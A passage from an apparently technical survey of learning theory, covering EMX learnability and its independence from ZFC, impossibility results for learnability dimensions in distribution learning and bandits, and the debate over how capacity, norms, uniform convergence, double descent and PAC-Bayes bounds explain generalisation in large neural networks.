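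Compressing two points to one is impossible on a domain larger than ℵ₀. Take a countably infinite subset Y. The finite sets we recover from single points of Y cover only countably many points, so some x lies outside all of them. For every y in Y, we must therefore compress the pair {x, y} to x. The set we recover from x would have to contain all of Y, but it is finite. By repeating this argument, we can show that compressing m + 1 points to m requires a domain of size at most ℵ_(m−1).

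### Independence from the axioms of set theory

The finite subsets of [0, 1] are therefore learnable exactly when the size of [0, 1], the *continuum*, is one of ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on. If the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, are consistent, they are compatible with the continuum hypothesis, which makes the continuum ℵ₁. In that case a learner exists whose expected risk after n examples is at most 2/(n + 1), or about 0.002 for n = 1,000. But the axioms are also compatible with a continuum larger than ℵₖ for every whole number k, and then no learner guarantees a risk below 1/3. So ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the finite subsets are learnable.

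No dimension of finite character can characterise EMX learnability. Ben-David and colleagues show this by comparing two models of set theory that have the same real numbers and the same finite subsets but different collections of functions. A dimension of finite character depends only on evidence from finitely many points and hypotheses, so it is the same in both models, but learnability differs between them.

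A dimension without finite character can still decide learnability. For classes in which any two sets are both contained in some set of the class, the size of the smallest compression scheme for arbitrarily large samples characterises learnability and bounds sample complexity, but finite evidence cannot always show that this size is at least a given number.

### Sample complexities that no number can index

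Lechner and Ben-David prove a different impossibility result, which does not depend on the axioms. When accuracy is measured by total variation distance, no dimension, even one without finite character, both characterises the learnability of classes of distributions and bounds their sample complexity.

Suppose such a dimension exists, with bound f(D, ε, δ). Fix δ = 1/7 and consider accuracies ε = 1/k. For each value of D, the bound is then a function of k, so there are only countably many such functions. Define

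g(k) = 1 + the largest of f(1, 1/k, 1/7), …, f(k, 1/k, 1/7).

For any fixed D, g(k) exceeds the bound for D whenever k is at least D. Therefore, if a learnable class needs more than g(k) examples to reach accuracy 1/k for every large k, its dimension cannot be finite.

Lechner and Ben-David build this class from distributions that put probability 1 − η on the number 0 and spread the remaining η evenly over a subset of {1, …, N}. Finding the distribution to within η/8 takes at least N/4 examples. For each k from 8 upwards, they set η = 8/k and N = 8(g(k) + 1), and combine all these distributions into one class. Learning this class to within 1/k then takes more than g(k) examples.

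The class is still learnable because, for any ε, all but finitely many of its distributions are within a small fraction of ε of the one that always gives 0. So the learner only has to choose from a finite list, although the list may grow extremely fast as ε shrinks.

The same argument works for regression with squared loss, or any continuous loss that is zero for a perfect prediction and positive for some error. A small function value replaces the small probability η, and each function takes that value on an arbitrary subset of N points and is zero elsewhere. The fat-shattering dimension of such a class can grow at any rate as the scale shrinks. The full curve of dimension against scale describes the class, but no single integer can. Lechner and Ben-David also rule out real-valued dimensions, provided the bounds increase with D. Without that condition, the digits of one real number could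 encode an entire sample complexity function.

They also rule out any dimension that characterises learnability and has finite character, even one that gives no information about sample sizes. For each k, take an unlearnable class of distributions that all lie within 1/k of the distribution that always gives 0. The dimension of this class would be infinite, so some finite set of its members is enough to show that the dimension is at least k. The union of these finite sets over all k would therefore also have infinite dimension, yet it is learnable for the same reason as before.

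### Bandit problems

In a *bandit problem*, the learner chooses actions, sees the reward of each, and tries to find a nearly best action. The problem lies outside the general setting because the learner's choices determine what it sees. The learner knows a class of possible reward functions, and one might hope that some dimension of this class determines how many tries it needs.

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no dimension of finite character decides bandit learnability when rewards have no noise. Any evidence that such a dimension is large involves only finitely many actions, so we can change the reward of another action to encode which action is best. This leaves the evidence intact and the dimension as large as before, but a learner now needs only two queries to find the best action.

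For example, suppose that one of 1,000 actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Finding the best action can take 999 queries. If we add an action with reward j/2000, where j is the number of the best action, querying the added action once reveals j. This does not work in classification, because the distribution P may never produce the informative point.

The proof applies to finite classes and needs no unusual axioms, but it requires exact rewards. If each reward has random noise with variance 1, distinguishing j/2000 from (j + 1)/2000 takes on the order of four million queries, far more than testing the 1,000 actions separately. Brukhim and colleagues note that simple parameters characterise bandit learning under sufficiently general noise, although the known upper and lower bounds are exponentially far apart.

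### Do the counterexamples matter?

The EMX result depends on learners that no computer could run. Its compression schemes for uncountable domains use the axiom of choice to order the points, without describing the order. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) shows that no learner for this problem is Borel measurable. Borel measurability is a mild regularity condition. If we require it, the finite subsets of [0, 1] are not learnable, and their learnability is no longer independent of ZFC.

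Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, proposes requiring that the learner be an algorithm or that the domain be countable. Either change removes this independence result, but Taylor concedes that neither is known to guarantee a dimension that characterises learnability.

In a related problem, limiting the size of the domain does make it possible to characterise learnability. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) consider learners that see only positive examples, must return a member of the class, and may not use random numbers. They use a class of VC dimension 2 whose hypotheses are single points and the sets A ∪ {b_j}, where A is a very large set and b_1, b_2, … are extra points. When the examples are spread over A, the learner has to include some b_j without knowing whether it is positive.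 Choosing j at random from a long list makes an error unlikely. For one choice of A, whether a deterministic rule can do as well is independent of ZFC. On every domain smaller than ℵ_ω (the first size above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on), including every countable domain, three combinatorial conditions characterise learnability.

Even where the VC dimension characterises learnability, we may be unable to find out whether it is finite, and this can happen with computable classes. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) gives an example in which each input is a natural number that stands for a pair of theorems of a formal system. The class contains every function that is 1 on finitely many pairs of contradictory theorems, possibly none, and 0 everywhere else. If the system is consistent, no such pairs exist, so the class contains only the zero function and has VC dimension 0; otherwise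 its VC dimension is infinite. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this class is learnable. Caro also shows that no algorithm can decide learnability for all computable binary classes.

These objections about infinite sets and computability do not affect Lechner and Ben-David's result, which uses distributions over the natural numbers. Their classes are unusual in how fast the sample complexity grows. If we call a class learnable only when the number of examples is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, their proof rules out only finite evidence whose size is bounded in advance, not evidence with no such bound, like that for the DS dimension.

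The fat-shattering dimension has a separate value for each scale, and together these values determine which classes are learnable in bounded regression. Hanneke and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Lechner and Ben-David that no such family of dimensions determines which classes of distributions are learnable.

Lechner and Ben-David observe that their constructions all use classes that are learnable to some coarse accuracy but not to every accuracy. In most problems with a known dimension, learnability to a fixed coarse accuracy implies learnability to any accuracy. But that property does not guarantee a dimension of finite character, because the finite subsets of [0, 1] have it too.

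## Does capacity explain why large neural networks generalise?

A neural network with a fixed architecture and two possible outputs usually has a finite VC dimension, so ERM learns the class of functions it can compute. For large networks, however, the dimension is so high that the resulting error bounds are too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. Many of these networks still do well on new data, and since about 2016 researchers have disagreed over whether any measure of capacity explains why.

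### The VC dimension of a network

Most modern networks are roughly piecewise linear. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max{0, x}. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between

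c · WL ln(W/L) and C · WL ln W

for some constants c and C. The dimension is therefore roughly the number of weights times the depth, up to a logarithm.

Depth matters because a deep network can store labels in the digits of a single weight, much as the sine classifier does. In the lower-bound construction, each of N weights stores m labels in its binary digits. The first layer selects a weight, and the later layers extract the digit for the given input. With N = 10,000 and m = 10, a network with 13 layers and 11,090 weights shatters 100,000 points.

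A realistic example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 1,735,178 weights. If we keep one output, to separate one class from the rest, the 2017 theorem bounds the VC dimension by about 116 million. This is far more than the 100,000 images in a double sample, so we have to allow for all 2^100,000 patterns. Even with no training errors, Vapnik's bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5, which tells us nothing, because no error rate exceeds 1. If the VC dimension were only as large as the number of weights, we would still need about 32 million images to bring the bound below 1.

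### Networks that fit random labels

Training might reach only a small part of this class, with a much lower capacity. In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the labels of the training images with random ones, while leaving the images, networks and training settings unchanged. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation. On the true labels, all three networks reached a training accuracy of 100%.

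| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

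Rademacher complexity measures this ability to fit random signs, so it should be near its maximum for a two-class version of the task. The experiment rules out any guarantee that depends only on the class of functions and holds for every distribution, because such a guarantee would have to cover the networks trained on random labels, whose generalisation gap is about 0.9. Restricting the class to networks that training can reach does not help unless the restriction depends on the labels. *Uniform stability*, which limits the effect of replacing one example even in the worst possible data set, fails for a similar reason.

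The experiment is consistent with VC theory, which does not claim that a class with high capacity generalises badly on every distribution. The experiment also does not rule out explanations based on measures of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, because these measures may be larger after training on random labels.

Explicit regularisation does not explain the results either. On ImageNet with true labels, switching off weight decay, dropout (randomly disabling units) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. But weight decay did affect capacity, since it prevented AlexNet from fitting random labels.

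### Norms and margins

For linear classifiers, a margin bound can replace the number of dimensions with the length of the weight vector. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) extended this to deep networks, where the margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the output can change with the input.

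Let A be this product, multiplied by a correction for how far the weights are from fixed reference matrices. If the inputs have length at most r, then with high probability every network satisfies, for every γ > 0,

error rate ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + order of rA/(γ√n),

up to logarithms and a small confidence term. The proof builds a cover for each layer in turn. An approximation error in one layer grows by at most the spectral norms of the later layers, which is why their product appears. The numbers of weights and classes enter only through logarithms or not at all.

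In experiments with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the product of norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by the complexity term they were clearly smaller for random labels. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure therefore distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. It is less convincing on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100 with true labels looked no better than those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

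The bound is usually far above 1. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 32 for five layers and more than a million for twenty.

### Testing the measures on thousands of networks

A measure can be useful even if its bound is loose, as long as it predicts which networks have larger generalisation gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and dropout, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained every network to about the same training loss. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

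The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure always ranks two networks in the same order as their gaps, −1 if it always reverses the order, and about 0 if it is uninformative. A measure that only detected depth would score 0.36 overall, so the researchers also varied one setting at a time and averaged the resulting scores. That average is 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

| Measure | Overall | Only depth varies | Average over single settings |
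|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The path norm combines the products of weights along all paths from input to output. Relative sharpness is high if changing the weights by a small fraction of their size can spoil the fit to the training data. The spectral bound did worse than guessing, mainly because deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps but larger products of norms.

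*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the averaging, arguing that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting within its scope and that a good average can hide complete failures. The study compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments that differed in width, depth, learning rate or sample size. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one kind of change, so none did better than chance by this worst-case standard. Most measures did reliably predict the effect of more data. The effects of changing width and depth were hard to predict with any of them, although some PAC-Bayes measures did well in a large share of the settings.

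A worst-case standard is severe because a measure fails if it does badly in even one setting. Dziugaite and colleagues themselves warn against expecting too much of these measures. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles its norm without changing its predictions, so the norm does not cause good generalisation. It can still predict generalisation when the training method makes the two correlate.

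### When uniform convergence fails for the trained networks

Norm bounds can also grow with sample size while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the norms grew so fast that the spectral bound rose like n^0.68. With four times as much data, the error roughly halves while the bound grows about 2.6-fold. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.

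Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself. They considered the smallest class that could give a guarantee, which contains only the hypotheses that training returns on typical samples from P. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is noise with D independent normal coordinates and a squared length of about 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the weight vector w is the sum of y_i x_i over the n training examples. Let n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The score of an example is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the classifier is correct.

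1. On a new example, the first part contributes 4 to the score. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The error rate is therefore only about 0.004%.
2. On a training example, the noise contributes an extra 32, because the weights contain that example's own noise. The score is about 36.
3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels. The scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong.
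4. Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original.

So for almost any sample, the class contains a classifier that misclassifies every point in the sample but is almost always right on new data. It is the classifier that training would return on the reversed sample. The largest gap in the class is therefore nearly 1, although every classifier in it has a tiny risk.

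They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in the resulting set, even with about 65,000 points, while its error on new points kept falling as the training set grew.

In these examples the empirical risk is higher than the risk, so the gap is in the harmless direction. For instance, one-sided uniform convergence holds trivially for the linear classifiers, because none of them has a risk above 0.01%. But we know this only from analysing their risk directly, so it can't explain why they generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result concerns two-sided bounds, the kind that existing techniques prove, and that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained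 with explicit regularisation.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this example is compatible with the theorem that binary classification is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. The theorem concerns all distributions together, whereas the example has one algorithm and one distribution.

Other replies keep uniform convergence but change what it applies to. In the linear example, we could delete the noise weights, bound the risk of the simple classifier that remains, and show separately that the noise rarely changes an answer. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Negrea et al. and Bartlett et al. obtained such results in 2020, but only for a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem. These results did not lead to tight bounds for ordinary networks on real data.

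### Bounds that cannot be tight everywhere

Many proposed guarantees bound the true risk by the empirical risk plus a penalty computed from the trained network and the training set. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that no such bound can be close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution when the class is large compared with the sample. If the VC dimension is at least twice the sample size, any such estimate of the true risk must sometimes be wrong by about 1/8 or more.

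This number comes from the setup used to prove that no rule learns a class of infinite VC dimension, where the inputs are uniform on 2n shattered points. Suppose a hypothesis h fits the sample. If the true labels agree with h everywhere, h has risk 0. If the unseen labels are coin tosses, its risk is about 1/4 or more. The hypothesis and the sample are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the risk based only on them is off by at least about 1/8 in one case.

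A bound may also use knowledge of the training algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues show a trade-off between what an algorithm can learn and how tight such a bound can be. For example, an algorithm that learns enough *parity functions* (which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even) cannot have a bound that is always within 1/4 of its risk. They conclude that a bound can be tight in this setting only under suitable assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, and suggest looking for bounds for specific combinations of the two. They acknowledge that researchers disagree over which published bounds the theorem covers. The theorem does not rule out a bound that is tight for the networks and data used in practice.

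### Double descent

In the usual picture, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model starts to overfit. In *double descent*, the error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit the training data and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2019, but in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

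Linear models show how this can happen. Suppose a single example has one feature, equal to 0.1, and a target of 1. The only weight that fits is 10, and an error of 0.1 in the target changes the weight by 1. If we add a second feature equal to 1, many pairs of weights fit. The shortest pair is about (0.1, 1), and the same error changes it by only about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models stochastic gradient descent, started at zero, finds the shortest solution, because every step adds a multiple of an input. Once a model can fit the data exactly, extra features can therefore make the solution smaller and less sensitive to noise.

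On one reading, double descent refutes the trade-off between fit and capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that Belkin and colleagues contrasted the classical search for a "sweet spot" with the modern practice of choosing networks large enough to fit the data easily.

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reply that VC theory explains the whole curve if we measure capacity correctly. They train a linear classifier with weight vector w on N random features and estimate its VC dimension as

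d = min(‖w‖², N) + 1.

For small N, the dimension d grows with the number of features. Past the point where the model fits the training data, d depends mainly on the norm, which falls. Support vector machines use the same strategy, holding the training error at zero and minimising capacity. Lee and Cherkassky put d into Vapnik's bound and compared the bound with the test error on handwritten fives and eights, using 800 training images. The bound followed both descents of the test error. Noisy labels raised the norm and flattened the second descent, and the best small model beat the large ones.

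Their curves are not guarantees, however. They replace Vapnik's constants 4 and 2 with 3 and 1, which they consider more realistic. For d = 50 and no training errors, this gives a bound of 0.71, while the proven constants give about 1.1. The formula for d requires inputs in a ball of radius 1, but they scale each feature to lie between −1 and 1, which allows a radius of up to √N. The norm is also known only after training, so the objection to margin bounds for support vector machines applies here too. The random features stay fixed, so the experiments do not test networks in which every layer is trained.

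Double descent refutes the trade-off if capacity means the number of parameters. A capacity measure that falls during the second descent avoids this conflict, but it must also predict generalisation in other cases, and Zhang and colleagues found that the norm often does not. When they fitted digits with a method that picks the solution with the smallest norm, better preprocessing of the images halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from 220 to 390. This comparison is rough because the two norms refer to different features. Alicia Curth and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for several simpler methods, the double descent curve becomes U-shaped again if we count *effective* parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this work does not address deep learning.

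### PAC-Bayes, compression and stability

The complexity term in the prior-weighted bound depends on the length of the network's own description rather than on the whole class. Wilson reports that such a bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. In the simple form of the bound, with 50,000 images and no training errors, this guarantee requires a description of about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte.

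Code length also passes the random-label test. Anyone who has the images and a network that fits their labels can recover the labels, so the network's code must in general be at least as long as a code for the labels. A code for random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound is at least 1.07.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace a single network with a distribution over networks. If we can perturb the weights without making the fit much worse, we need not specify them precisely, which lowers the penalty in the bound. This may be why sharpness did well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to get an informative bound for networks trained on handwritten digits, although the same kind of bound was uninformative for random labels.

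These guarantees often apply to a compressed or randomised network instead of the original. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the modification removes small irregularities in the decision boundary that make uniform convergence fail. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee almost nothing for the unmodified classifiers in their examples.

Stability avoids the problem in their linear example. If we leave out one training example, its score drops from about 36 to about 4, so the classifier still gets it right. The small gap follows from this, without a bound for any other classifier. Stability is harder to guarantee for deep networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the existing analysis of stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses allows only a few passes over the data. Weaker forms of stability that depend on the data can distinguish true labels from random ones, but they have been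 difficult to use.

### What the older theory explains

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. A model that can represent almost any function can still be biased towards simple ones, and the prior-weighted bound describes this case. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no layers to train, can fit CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still generalise reasonably well. On this view, a large network generalises because it fits the data and has a short description.

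In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues replied that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a class to a small generalisation gap without assuming that the world is simple. The prior-weighted bound is also valid for any data, but it is tight only if networks that fit the data have short codes under the chosen prior. Description length depends on the language, so choosing a prior means making an assumption about the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest several possible justifications for this assumption, such as regularities in the world or the way people collect and organise data, but endorse none of them.

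The two sides agree about the theorems. Wilson is right that older bounds can certify particular large networks, and recent bounds for language models tighten as the models grow. Gastpar and colleagues support the reply by showing that a bound of this kind cannot be tight for every algorithm and distribution. The success of a compression bound is therefore evidence about the data and the training as well as the network.

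It is still unclear why training finds such networks. Stochastic gradient descent has been suggested as the reason, but Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full data set did nearly as well, and drawing weights at random until a network fitted the data also gave competitive results. He suggests that solutions which tolerate changes to their weights fill a larger share of the space as networks grow, which would make them easier to find and to compress. But he says it is still an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.
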